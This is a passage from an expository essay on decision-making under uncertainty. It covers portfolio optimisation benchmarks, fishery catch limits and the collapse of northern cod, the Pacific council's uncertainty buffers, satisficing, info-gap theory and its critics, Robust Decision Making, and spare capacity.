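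*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the original study with data up to 2023 and subtracted trading costs. Again, no model beat equal weights on every dataset, although more models beat them on some datasets than in the original study. The plain Markowitz portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on the US shares with four factors, compared with 0.19 for equal weights. On the industry data, its ratio was 0.06, compared with 0.22 for equal weights. To benefit from the model, an investor would have had to know in advance which dataset suited it.

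Choosing models by their results on a few popular datasets can also mislead researchers. This bias is the optimiser's curse again, with portfolio rules as the options and published tests as the estimates. To avoid it, Li uses many datasets to compare equal weights with 13 optimising rules that earlier papers had reported as better.

### What caution adds

Shrinkage and limits on holdings both make portfolios less extreme, and a limit can act like a form of shrinkage. In the example with estimated returns of 8% and 7%, shrinking both halfway to their average gives 7.75% and 7.25%, and the weights fall from 180% and −80% to 115% and −15%. Banning short selling gives 100% and 0%. An investor free to sell short would choose the same weights if the second estimate were 7.6% instead of 7%, so the ban in effect raises the lower estimate.

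Similarly, *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a proof by Jagannathan and Ma that banning short selling in a minimum-variance portfolio has the same effect as shrinking the covariances of the assets the ban affects. This explains how a constraint the investor knows to be wrong can still improve results.

Ambiguity-averse investors apply maximin to a set of possible return distributions instead of trusting one. As their distrust grows without limit, their portfolio converges to a fixed one that depends on how they describe the uncertainty. In a model by Garlappi, Uppal and Wang, which DeMiguel and colleagues discuss, the limit is the minimum-variance portfolio. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* cites a 2012 proof in which the limit is the equally weighted portfolio.

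A simplified version shows where the two limits come from. Suppose only the expected returns are in doubt. If the possible errors are in proportion to the assets' volatility, the worst case lowers the portfolio's expected return by a multiple of its volatility, so an investor with extreme distrust minimises volatility. If the errors may be equally large for every asset, the worst case lowers the expected return by a multiple of √(w₁² + w₂² + …), where the w's are the weights, and this is smallest when all the weights are equal. For two uncorrelated assets with volatilities of 10% and 20%, an investor with extreme distrust would hold 80% and 20% in the first case, and 50% of each in the second. Equal weights can therefore be optimal for someone who distrusts the model completely, but this depends on which errors they consider possible.

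In recent tests, ambiguity-averse methods have had little advantage over simpler ones. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) compared several with a Markowitz portfolio that used shrunken covariances. The shrinkage portfolio had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.745 and beat all the distributional methods after trading costs. An equally weighted portfolio and one based on the expected returns implied by market prices did better still.

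Tests of shrinkage have given mixed results. *Shrinkage Estimators for Mean and Covariance* (2026) scores portfolios by their efficiency for several types of investor. For one type, a portfolio using a selected combination of shrinkage estimators scored 1.15 on Dow Jones shares, compared with 0.93 for the plain Markowitz portfolio. On India's Nifty index it scored 1.01, slightly below the Markowitz portfolio's 1.03. The combination was among the best of those tested, so some of its lead may be luck.

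*From Classical Optimization to Bayesian Integration* (2026) reports that a portfolio with diversification constraints beat the unconstrained optimum, although the constrained portfolio had looked worse in the data used to choose it. The result agrees with the earlier studies but adds little to them, because the test covered only October to December 2025.

Good methods are hard to tell apart, even in long tests. The 348 months of data in *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* were enough to reliably detect only Sharpe ratio differences of at least 0.1 to 0.15. The error of such a comparison shrinks with the square root of the test's length, so detecting a difference of 0.05 would take four to nine times as much data, or 116 to 261 years.

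## Setting catch limits for fisheries

The long-run catch from a fish stock depends on how heavily people fish it, in the same way that a bettor's growth depends on the size of the stake. A fishery manager has to decide how much fishing to allow without being able to count the fish, and a large enough overestimate of the stock can lead to its destruction and the loss of future catches.

### Maximum sustainable yield

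A *stock* is a population of one species that managers treat as a unit. In the Schaefer model, named after the biologist Milner Schaefer, a stock of size B grows each year by

rB(1 − B/K)

where K is the size of the unfished stock and r is the growth rate of a very small one. Growth is low when there are few fish to breed, and also when the stock is close to K and food runs short.

Suppose boats remove a fraction F of the stock each year. The stock settles where growth equals the catch, at B = K(1 − F/r), and the annual catch is then

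FB = FK(1 − F/r)

The long-run catch is highest when F = r/2. The stock is then half its unfished size, and the catch is rK/4, which biologists call the *maximum sustainable yield*. If the fishing rate is c times r/2, the long-run catch is c(2 − c) times the maximum.

| Fishing rate (% of the best rate) | Long-run catch (% of the maximum) | Stock (% of unfished size) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 75 |
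| 80 | 96 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 120 | 96 | 40 |
| 150 | 75 | 25 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

Fishing at 80% of the best rate gives up 4% of the catch and leaves 20% more fish in the sea. It can also be more profitable, because the boats do a fifth less fishing. If fishing at the best rate costs half the value of the catch, fishing at 80% of that rate raises profit by 12%. Fishing at 120% of the best rate also loses only 4% of the catch, but it leaves a smaller stock. At twice the best rate, the stock disappears.

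Many managers set a limit in tonnes instead of a fishing rate, and setting a fixed tonnage too high does much more damage than setting a rate too high. Suppose r is 0.4 and K is 100,000 tonnes, so that the best rate is 20% a year and the maximum sustainable yield is 10,000 tonnes. If the stock starts at 50,000 tonnes and boats take 12,000 tonnes every year, it is gone in about 13 years. The first half of the decline takes more than nine years and the second half only three and a half, because the same catch is a growing share of a shrinking stock. With a fixed quota of 8,000 tonnes, the stock would rise to 72% of its unfished size, and it could recover from any level above 28%.

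Managers can avoid the collapse by lowering the quota as the stock shrinks, but only if they notice that it is shrinking.

### The collapse of northern cod

Northern cod, which live off southern Labrador and on the northern Grand Bank of Newfoundland, once supported the largest cod fishery in the world. In 1988 the catch limit was 266,000 tonnes, according to Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism* (2026), which summarises a Canadian Affairs report. Four years later Canada imposed a moratorium on fishing, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs.

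Overestimates of the stock contributed to the collapse. Optimistic long-term forecasts encouraged the industry to build more fishing capacity than the stock could support, and optimistic assessments led managers to set catch limits too high.

A common explanation for the overestimates is that scientists relied too heavily on commercial catch rates. Crews look for places where fish are still plentiful, so their catch per hour can stay high while the stock declines. If catch rates vary with the square root of the stock but managers assume they are proportional to it, a stock that has fallen by three quarters will appear to have fallen by half.

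In the example above, suppose managers estimate the stock correctly when it is at half its unfished size, and always allow boats to take 20% of the estimated stock. If the stock then falls by three quarters, the boats take 40% of the real stock, which is twice the best rate. If the stock drops below about 19% of its unfished size, the quota exceeds the stock's growth and the stock shrinks to nothing. With accurate estimates, the same 20% rule would let the stock recover from any level.

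Over-reliance on commercial catch rates may not fully explain the collapse. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* points out that researchers have not checked every supposed lesson of the collapse against the data. It tests this explanation by re-estimating the stock's past size and comparing several possible relationships between catch rates and abundance.

Scientists also disagreed about what killed the fish. Assessment biologists at first concluded that more cod had been dying of natural causes. In *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, Myers and Cadigan (1994) noted that this conclusion assumed that errors in the survey estimates were independent, and they built a statistical model to test it. The assumption would fail if, for example, a survey missed cod of every age in the same year.

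Another theory was that too few young fish had joined the stocks. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, examined six Canadian cod stocks that had collapsed by 1993. They found no drop in the number of young fish, although their data would almost certainly have revealed an overall drop of 20%. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) concluded that increased fishing had caused the declines and often the collapses. It also found that fishing mortality kept rising as the stocks collapsed, as happens when quotas lag behind a shrinking stock.

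At the growth rate in the example, an unfished stock would rise from 1% to 50% of its full size in less than 12 years. But northern cod took 34 years to return to what the Canadian government calls the healthy zone, a status Fisheries and Oceans Canada announced in *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026). A manager who had counted on recovering quickly from any mistake would have greatly underestimated the harm from this one.

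In June 2026 the Canadian government raised the commercial catch limit for Northern cod from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes, still less than a quarter of the 1988 limit. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* puts the total harvest rate at 12% of the stock. If the stock were half as large as estimated, the same catch would take 24%. The decision covers a single year, so the department will soon have a chance to correct an error.

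Environmental groups think the increase came too soon. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) objects that the department shifted its benchmarks for rebuilding and played down warning signs, including low productivity, fewer older fish and limited food. The group expects total removals, including recreational and foreign catches, to exceed 65,000 tonnes. Oceans North (2026) is also concerned about the higher limit. The dispute over benchmarks matters because a stock can enter the healthy zone without growing if the boundary changes.

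Other cod stocks in the region have not recovered. The northern Gulf stock remains in the government's critical zone, with no directed commercial fishery. *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026) reports no sign of recovery in a neighbouring stock.

### How US law sets the buffer

American law requires managers to set the permitted catch below the estimated limit. The Magnuson-Stevens Act, as revised in 2006, requires eight regional councils to set annual catch limits. *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) describes how the Pacific council sets these limits for the fish it manages off the west coast.

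Scientists estimate the *overfishing limit*, which is the catch that would result this year from fishing at the rate expected to produce the maximum sustainable yield. They also estimate the uncertainty of this figure as a standard deviation σ on a logarithmic scale. Managers then choose P*, the acceptable probability that the permitted catch exceeds the true limit. The law caps P* at 0.5, and the council's plan for these fish lowers the cap to 0.45.

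The two numbers determine the buffer. If the logarithm of the true limit is normally distributed around the logarithm of the estimate, the permitted catch is

estimated limit × exp(zσ)

where z is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability P*. For P* = 0.45, z is −0.126. With σ = 0.36, the permitted catch is exp(−0.045), or 95.6% of the estimated limit, so the buffer is 4.4%. With σ = 0.5 the buffer is 6.1%.

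| σ | Buffer if P* = 0.45 | Buffer if P* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.36 | 4.4% | 8.7% |
| 0.50 | 6.1% | 11.9% |
| 1.00 | 11.8% | 22.4% |
| 2.00 | 22.2% | 39.8% |

Most stocks have a P* of 0.45, and the rest have 0.40. Some rules for marine mammals are stricter. Ralston and colleagues mention one that bases the permitted number of deaths on the 20th percentile of the latest abundance estimate, which is 34% below the central estimate when σ = 0.5.

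### Why the Pacific council raised its figure

The value of σ is also an estimate, and the obvious way to estimate it gives a value that is too small. This method uses the margin of error from a stock assessment, which is calculated on the assumption that the assessment's model is correct. Ralston and colleagues found that these margins averaged 18% of the estimated stock across 17 well-studied west coast stocks.

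They then compared successive assessments of the same stock, 81 in all, and measured how far their estimates for the same year differed. This variation was about twice as large, equivalent to a σ of 0.36. In fifteen assessments of Pacific whiting, one of the best-studied stocks, estimates of the 1985 spawning stock ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes.

Assessments of poorly understood stocks can seem more precise than assessments of well-understood ones. When analysts have little data, they often fix quantities such as the natural death rate at assumed values, which the model then treats as certain. The latest assessment of shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish, had a stated error of only 9%, tied for the lowest of the 17 stocks, yet its successive assessments differed more than those of any other stock (a σ of 0.92).

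Ralston and colleagues called 0.36 a lower bound. It reflected disagreement between assessments about past fish numbers, but the overfishing limit also depends on future numbers and on the fraction that boats can safely take. It also left out any errors that all the assessments shared.

Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2019), in *Leveraging scientific uncertainty in fisheries management for estimating among-assessment variation*, measured the uncertainty of the overfishing limit directly. They projected the limit from the same starting years using each of 18 assessments of seven stocks, then compared the projections. Depending on the method, σ was between 0.44 and 0.56. For spawning stock size alone, the same projections gave a σ of 0.32 to 0.41, so the earlier measure had left out much of the uncertainty.

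The Pacific Fishery Management Council's scientific committee took a σ of 0.439 from this work and raised it to 0.50, because the seven stocks varied less between assessments than the full set did. The committee's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) recommends doubling σ for stocks with less reliable assessments and quadrupling it for those with the least data. Except for the stocks with the least data, σ also grows by 7.5% of its initial value for each year that the assessment ages. After nine such increases, the buffer for a well-studied stock with P* = 0.45 reaches 10.0%.

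The Pacific Fishery Management Council adopted the new values, according to its *March 2019 Council Meeting Decision Summary Document* (2019). *SSC's Ecosystem-Based Management and Groundfish Subcommittees Report* (2023), also from the council, still lists σ, P* and the age penalty among the tools in use. Privitera-Johnson and Punt think even the new estimates are probably too low, because the projections assume that growth, natural deaths and breeding success will stay the same.

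The revision made little difference to the risk of exceeding the true limit. If σ is really 0.5, a buffer of 4.4% gives a 46.4% chance of exceeding it instead of the intended 45%. Because P* is so close to one half, the permitted catch stays near the central estimate whatever σ is. The managers' choice of P* matters more, since lowering it from 0.45 to 0.40 nearly doubles the buffer.

### What a buffer gains

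A traveller should accept well under a 1% chance of missing the last train, but exceeding the overfishing limit slightly does very little harm, so a 45% chance of exceeding it is less reckless than it seems. The danger comes from exceeding the limit by a lot, and P* doesn't distinguish between a catch 1% too high and one twice the true limit.

The Schaefer model gives a rough idea of the consequences. Suppose that the estimated size of the stock has a σ of 0.5 and that managers never correct the error, so the fishing rate is always the same multiple of the best rate. The table shows the long-run catch, averaged over the possible errors, and the chance that boats fish at more than twice the best rate, which destroys the stock.

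| Buffer | Average long-run catch (% of the maximum) | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 8.3% |
| 6.1% (P* = 0.45) | 79 | 6.5% |
| 11.9% (P* = 0.40) | 80 | 5.1% |
| 22.5% | 81 | 2.9% |
| 40% | 78 | 0.8% |

The average catch is highest with a buffer of about 22.5%, well above the usual legal buffer, but it hardly changes between no buffer and a 40% buffer. Over the same range, the chance of collapse falls by a factor of ten. A buffer is therefore useful mainly for preventing disasters. It recovers little of the catch lost to bad estimates, which is about a fifth of the maximum catch throughout this range.

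The calculation exaggerates the danger, because new assessments usually reveal some errors before a stock collapses. It also counts only the long-run catch, so it ignores the cost to people in the industry of smaller catches during the years a stock takes to grow to its new level.

### The fishing industry's objection

In the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Groundfish Advisory Subpanel Report on the New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019), the council's advisory panel for the groundfish industry wrote that the new method "fails to protect against lost potential economic and community opportunities", although councils also have a legal duty to limit economic harm. The committee had worked out the age penalty by comparing its central forecast with a pessimistic one, and the panel asked it to include an optimistic one as well. The panel also argued that a better measure of uncertainty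 should allow managers to be less cautious elsewhere, for example in choosing P*.

The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Groundfish Management Team Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) estimated the effect on catch limits by repeating old projections with the new buffers. For petrale sole, a well-studied flatfish, the buffer in the last year of the projection rose from 4.4% to 10.8%, but the catch limit fell by only 3%, from 2,831 to 2,749 tonnes. Smaller catches in earlier years had left more fish in the sea, which raised the overfishing limit by 4%.

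The catch limit for Oregon's black rockfish would fall by more, because its assessment is less reliable and the buffer is therefore larger. In the last year, the limit was 10% lower, at 456 tonnes instead of 506. The state's recreational fishery had already closed early in 2017 because of concerns about this species, which hurt charter businesses and coastal towns that depend on tourists. The management team thought that lower bag limits had brought some charter operators close to a tipping point.

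The smooth curve of the Schaefer model omits this kind of loss. A charter business that closes after a few poor seasons may not reopen when the catch recovers, so setting the limit too low can also cause a sharp loss. The panel was right that neither σ nor P* measures this loss. Managers could allow for it by choosing a higher P*, but for most stocks P* was already at the maximum in the council's plan.

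Better information can also reduce the loss. For a stock at the end of the ten-year schedule, a new assessment that left the overfishing limit unchanged would cut the buffer from 10.0% to 6.1% and raise the permitted catch by about 4%. But the panel warned that the council had fewer people to carry out assessments just as demand for them was likely to grow.

### When assessments are too optimistic

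A buffer based on σ is designed for estimates that are as likely to be too low as too high. If assessments overstate the limit by 20% on average, a catch set with a 6.1% buffer has about a 59% chance of exceeding the true limit when σ is 0.5.

Such a bias can arise even when every assessment is honest. Suppose a stock has not changed since an accurate assessment, and reviewers repeat one in five of the new assessments that come out lower than the old one but accept all those that come out higher. With σ = 0.5, this selective repetition raises the average estimate by about 4%, and the chance of exceeding the limit with a 6.1% buffer rises from 45% to 49.5%. In this example, this form of the optimiser's curse cancels nearly all the protection that the buffer was meant to provide.

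In *Uncertainty in Stock Assessments Impacts Harvest Rates*, Wiedenmann and Jensen found that harvest rates for New England groundfish had averaged 151% above their target since 2004, even though catches averaged 29% below the catch targets. The largest cause was that assessments had overestimated the number of fish.

If a single stock had both of those averages, with a catch 0.71 times the target catch and a fishing rate 2.51 times the target rate, its assessment would have overstated the stock by a factor of about 3.5. If estimates were unbiased and σ were 0.5, an error that large would occur less than 1% of the time, so random error alone can hardly explain it as an average result. To fish at the intended rate, managers would have needed to set the catch about 72% below the target, and no buffer in the Pacific council's schedule is that large.

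## Aiming for good enough instead of best

Fishery managers subtract a buffer from an estimated limit, whereas decision-makers who satisfice start from the result they need. Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisfice" in the 1950s, and Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) find that research on satisficing has since grown into two largely unconnected literatures. One reason to satisfice is that searching for the best option takes time and effort. Another is that the option that looks best may look that way only because the model is wrong.

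### The cost of looking further

Simon's satisficer sets an *aspiration level*, examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. For example, someone looking for a flat might score each one from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Each viewing takes time and effort equivalent to 2 points. If the best flat so far scores t, one more viewing improves on it by (100 − t)²/200 on average. This average gain is 2 points when t = 80, so the flat hunter should take the first flat that scores at least 80.

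Holding out for a score of 80 takes five viewings on average and gives an average score of 90, or 80 after deducting points for the viewings. Holding out for 95 would take an average of 20 viewings and leave 57.5. Settling for 65 would leave 76.8, so aiming 15 points too high loses about seven times as many points as aiming 15 points too low.

Here satisficing is the same as optimising with the effort of searching included. But the flat hunter has to know how scores are distributed, and Simon argued that real people usually lack the time and mental capacity for such calculations. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, distinguish Simon's search rule from a stronger view that Slote defended in 1984. Slote thought a seller may reasonably accept a good price for a house even when a higher one is available with no extra effort.

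The first reason for satisficing weakens as the penalty for searching shrinks. If each viewing subtracted 0.02 points, the best aspiration level would be 98. Protection against error can be valuable even when searching has no penalty, but an aspiration level alone doesn't guarantee it. A powerful search may find an option that reaches the level only because of an error, which is why quantilisers choose at random among the better ordinary options.

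### Measuring how wrong the model can be

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim built a theory around the second reason and called it *info-gap theory*, after the gap between what a decision-maker knows and what they need to know. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, applies it to choosing among options with unreliable estimates. The analysis has three ingredients:

- A *nominal model*, which contains the best available estimates.
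- A family of nested sets of possible errors, one for each size h. The set for h = 0 contains only the nominal model, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones.
- A required result, r.

The *robustness* of an option is the largest h at which the option still meets the requirement, whichever possibility in the set is true:

robustness = max { h : worst result within error h ≥ r }

The decision-maker doesn't have to state how likely any error is, or how large errors can be.

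Raising the requirement cannot increase robustness, which is the largest model error at which the requirement is still certain to be met. If every result within a given error meets a higher requirement, all of those results also meet a lower one. The largest tolerable error is therefore at least as large under the lower requirement.

If the requirement equals the result that the model predicts for its best option, that option just meets the requirement when the model is exactly right. It can't tolerate any error if arbitrarily small errors can make its result worse. The exception is an option whose result small errors can't reduce, such as a guaranteed payment. Options that the model ranks lower don't meet the requirement even without an error.

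When the peak is smooth, the first small reductions in the target add the most robustness. If an error of h in the peak's location lowers the result by ½kh², then accepting a result c below the predicted maximum makes it possible to tolerate an error of up to √(2c/k). Accepting 1% less than the maximum therefore gives half as much robustness as accepting 4% less. If the loss is instead proportional to the error, each reduction of the same size adds the same amount of robustness.

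Suppose the model predicts a result of 10 for option A and 8 for option B. Each unit of error can lower A's result by up to 5 and B's by up to 1, so with h units of error the worst results are 10 − 5h and 8 − h. Setting each equal to r, the lowest acceptable result, gives a robustness of (10 − r)/5 for A and 8 − r for B.

| Required result | Robustness of A | Robustness of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | fails without any error |
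| 9 | 0.2 | fails without any error |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |

A is more robust if the required result is above 7.5, and B is more robust if it is below. Someone who trusts the model and wants the highest predicted result chooses A in every row. A *robust satisficer*, who chooses the most robust way of meeting a requirement, chooses B if a result of 7 is enough, although B's predicted result is 2 units lower. Ben-Haim uses the term "innovation dilemma" for a choice between an option that looks better and one that is less uncertain, in a chapter whose abstract Sniedovich (2022) reproduces.

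### A norm or a compromise

Simon saw satisficing as a compromise. An ideal reasoner with unlimited capacity would maximise, but ordinary people can't, so they satisfice. In *What Makes a Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue that even an ideal reasoner should practise robust satisficing when nobody can give meaningful probabilities. The reasoner should then choose the option most robust to error, because more thinking can't supply the missing information.

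Their main example is a 17-year-old choosing a college. The textbook method is to score each college on features such as its biology department and social life, multiply each score by the importance of the feature, and add up the results. But the student may be wrong about the departments, about what will matter to her in two years, and about how she will feel once she is there. She can't predict at all whether she will get along with her roommate. Schwartz and colleagues think she could name a probability of loving biology at a particular college if pressed, but they doubt the number would mean anything.

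They suggest that the student ask how much could go wrong at each college before it stopped being satisfactory. In their illustration, Brown has three biologists in her field and Swarthmore has one, so Brown would remain acceptable if one left. Brown also has strong programmes in other subjects she might move to. They maintain that she can make this comparison without judging probabilities.

The comparison assumes that the departures are similarly plausible. If Brown's three biologists all depended on one expiring grant and Swarthmore's had a permanent post, counting biologists would give the wrong answer, and the student would have to judge which departures were more plausible. Similarly, the comparison of A and B assumes that a unit of error means the same thing for both.

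Schwartz and colleagues add that robustness may be a useful criterion even when probabilities are available. The predicted results for several excellent colleges may be too close to separate, like those for lime rates near the top of the profit curve, yet the colleges may differ considerably in how they would turn out if something went wrong. Choosing the more robust one then sacrifices almost nothing in predicted results.

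They also consider a critic who would add robustness to the utility function and maximise the total. They reply that the new function would contain estimates too, for example of how variable the results are, so one should satisfice that function and maximise robustness to errors in those estimates. They deny that this leads to an infinite regress, provided the decision-maker is willing to judge what they do and don't know.

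The argument for aiming for good enough has a harder problem with how to set the required result. Its example is an investor who wants $1 million at retirement and seeks the strategy that will provide it under the widest range of conditions. The target is clear if a pension scheme or a debt fixes the amount. But most students have no exact standard for an acceptable college. The choice between A and B reverses when the required result is 7.5, so a student who can't say whether they need 7 or 8 gets no recommendation.

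### Sniedovich's objections

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap theory since at least 2007. He objects that it analyses errors only near an estimate, which makes it unsuitable for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be very poor. He also objects that it is a version of maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald had introduced decades earlier. His 2010 article, *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, equates info-gap's robustness measure with an established one called the *radius of stability*.

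The analysis can miss how well an option performs beyond its first failure. Suppose the error can be anything from 0 to 100. Option C meets the requirement for errors up to 2 and fails above that. Option D fails only for errors between 1 and 1.5. C has a robustness of 2 and D has a robustness of 1, so a robust satisficer chooses C. But if every error from 0 to 100 is equally likely, C succeeds 2% of the time and D 99.5%. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 12* (2009) graphs a similar case in which the more robust option violates the requirement almost everywhere.

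Ben-Haim's definition puts no upper limit on h, so it doesn't restrict the analysis to small errors in advance. But the calculation stops at the smallest error that breaks the requirement, so results at larger errors don't count. This makes no difference for A and B, whose worst results only get worse as the error grows, but it matters when an option can fail for moderate errors and succeed for larger ones, or when even the most robust option has a small robustness. A robustness of 0.5 is reassuring only if errors are probably smaller than 0.5, and the theory provides no way to judge that.

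Critics are right that info-gap is mathematically a form of maximin. In the equivalent game, the decision-maker chooses an option and an error size h, and an opponent then chooses the worst possibility within h. The payoff is h if the option still meets the requirement and zero if it doesn't. Applying maximin to this game selects the most robust option.

Ben-Haim (2015) takes up both objections in a list of frequently asked questions. In a paper with Schwartz and Dacso, he describes the worst-case rule as closely related to robust satisficing but different in two ways. The ordinary worst-case rule doesn't help when nobody can specify the worst outcome, as is sometimes the case. They also say that robust satisficing aims at an acceptable outcome under many conditions, whereas the worst-case rule insures against disaster. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 21*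 (2010), his response to the paper, Sniedovich denies that the method maximises the range of satisfactory outcomes, and option D supports him.

The more substantial difference is that ordinary maximin requires the size of the largest possible error, while info-gap requires the result that must be achieved. With errors of up to 0.3, the worst results are 8.5 for A and 7.7 for B, so maximin favours A. With errors of up to 1, they are 5 and 7, so it favours B. The choice reverses at an error of 0.5, where the two options are also equally robust. Both methods therefore use the same two lines, which show how each option's worst result falls as the error grows. The better method depends on whether the decision-maker knows more about their needs or about the model's errors.

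### Voting by possible futures

Mogensen and Thorstad examine a related method, Robust Decision Making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed around 2000. Analysts simulate each policy in many possible futures and look for one that performs acceptably in most of them. In an early application, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions. The combination did better than a tax alone when severe climate damage and departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely.

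Mogensen and Thorstad first ask whether such a method brings back the probabilities it was meant to avoid. To say that a policy succeeds in "more" futures, an analyst needs a way to measure sets of futures, and such a measure behaves like a uniform probability distribution. The method can instead count how many of the probability distributions that fit the evidence support the policy. But if one of them is correct and the analyst gives each a weight, the weights combine them into a single distribution, as they did for the bettor who was unsure of the odds.

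Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the objection can be avoided if the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. In that case no member of the committee is the correct one, so the weights are not probabilities of being correct. But this reply doesn't work when the method counts futures directly, because exactly one future will occur, and they think the objection is harder to answer there.

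They also ask why analysts should count the distributions under which a policy is good enough rather than those under which it is best. Suppose 40% of the committee prefers a tax and 60% prefers a tax combined with subsidies. If the analyst splits the combined policy into two versions with different subsidies, each may get 30% of the votes, and the tax wins. Adding a minor variant shouldn't change the winner. If members can instead vote for every policy they find acceptable, supporters of one version will probably approve of the other too, and the tax will lose.

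This advantage depends on a fixed standard of what is acceptable. RAND's researchers usually judge a policy by its *regret*, how far it falls short of the best available policy. If a shortfall of 10 is tolerable, a policy that scores 70 is acceptable when the best alternative scores 75, but becomes unacceptable if someone proposes one that scores 85. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, especially for catastrophes, since a climate that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. They add that other voting systems may do better than approval voting without any standard of acceptability, and they reach no firm verdict on robust satisficing.

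### When an expected-utility maximiser would agree

In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, Ben-Haim (2016) offers a partial answer to people who prefer probabilities. The paper discusses *proxy theorems*, which give the conditions under which the more robust option is also more likely to meet the requirement. In the simplest case, each option's result is normally distributed around its predicted value, with a standard deviation proportional to the option's loss per unit of error.

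If the standard deviation is 2.5 for A and 0.5 for B, A has an 88% chance of reaching 7 and B has a 98% chance. For a requirement of 8, the chances are 79% and 50%. At 7.5, where the options are equally robust, both chances are 84%. Doubling both standard deviations would change the chances but not the ranking, so the decision-maker needs to know only their ratio to rank the options.

But the ratio has to be about right. B is more likely than A to reach 7 only if its standard deviation is less than a third of A's. The general condition is that the sets of errors and the true probabilities must be *coherent*, meaning that they carry overlapping information. In Ben-Haim's example of a failure, the sets widen for the options whose true results are more concentrated. A decision-maker who knows nothing about the probabilities can't check whether the two are coherent.

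When the condition holds, someone who assigns a utility of 1 to any result that meets the requirement and 0 to every other result will make the same choice as a robust satisficer. *Why More is less* (Ben-Haim, 2016) applies the theorems to survival, where this utility function is realistic because an animal that needs a certain amount of food to live through the night gains little from a surplus and dies if it falls short.

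In most human decisions, the size of the result also matters. If utility equals the result plus a bonus for reaching 7, B is the better choice only when the bonus is more than about 22 units, over twice A's predicted result. Ordinary risk aversion can also justify B, even when there is no required minimum. Someone who subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average result will prefer B if the multiple is above one third. An expected-utility maximiser can therefore have good reasons to choose the less ambitious option, but matches the robust satisficer on every choice only in special cases.

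### Spare capacity for the unforeseen

Slack can also be resources that nobody has assigned to a task. Queues show why this is valuable. In the simplest model, patients arrive at random at a clinic with one doctor, and the lengths of consultations are exponentially distributed with an average of 10 minutes. If the doctor is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average time from arrival to departure is 10/(1 − ρ) minutes.

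| Planned use of the doctor's time | Average visit if the forecast is right (minutes) | Average visit if demand is 5% higher (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 21 |
| 80% | 50 | 63 |
| 90% | 100 | 182 |
| 95% | 200 | 4,000 |

These are long-run averages, and a real clinic would close for the night before a queue grew that long. But a forecast error does more harm when the schedule uses nearly all the doctor's time. The same 5% error adds 13 minutes to the wait at a clinic that planned for 80% use and more than an hour at one that planned for 90%.

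A manager who knows how demand varies can calculate the best margin, as the traveller did. The informal argument for spare capacity is that it helps with events nobody thought to include in the calculation. An unassigned hour is useful if a colleague falls ill, a computer fails or an unexpected opportunity arises, and the manager doesn't need to know in advance which it will be. A more specific reserve, such as an extra box of syringes, helps only with the problem it was bought for.

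The drawback is that the possibility of unforeseen problems can be used to justify any amount of slack. Past surprises provide some guidance, even if their causes were all different. If unexpected problems took up at least 10% of staff time in most of the last 20 months, a plan that leaves 2% free is probably too tight. The planner still has to estimate how much time surprises will take, but doesn't have to predict what they will be.

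### Trying less hard

A similar argument for restraint applies when the goal is only partly stated. An assistant looking for the cheapest conference venue might first consider hotels near the station. With more effort they could find a cheaper school hall, then an even cheaper unheated warehouse an hour from the nearest bus stop. Familiar options tend to meet requirements that nobody thought to mention, such as heating, and the harder the assistant searches for a low price, the further they move from those options.

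The assistant could stop at a reasonably cheap hotel or spend more time finding out what the organisers want. Clarifying the goal is often worthwhile. Suppose each doubling of the time spent on this makes the result 10% better, and the result is otherwise proportional to the time left for searching. The assistant should then spend about 12% of the total time clarifying the goal. If each doubling makes the result 20% better, the share rises to 21%. The organisers will still leave some requirements unmentioned, so a less extreme search remains useful.

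Pushing hard toward a goal can also distort people's judgement, because it gives them a motive to believe the goal is worthwhile and less time to consider that it might not be. This is most dangerous when they don't know whether their work does good or harm, as with a new regulation that could backfire. It matters less for someone distributing a vaccine with well-established benefits.

Suppose a project does one unit of good for each unit of effort if it is beneficial, and one unit of harm if it isn't. People who work at full effort have a 10% chance of recognising a harmful project in time to avoid the harm. Those who work at 80% effort have a 50% chance, and neither group abandons a beneficial project. If the project has a 60% chance of being beneficial, full effort does 0.24 units of net good on average and 80% effort does 0.32. If the chance is 95%, full effort does about 0.91 and 80%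 effort does 0.74. Working at 80% effort is better when the chance is below about 71%.

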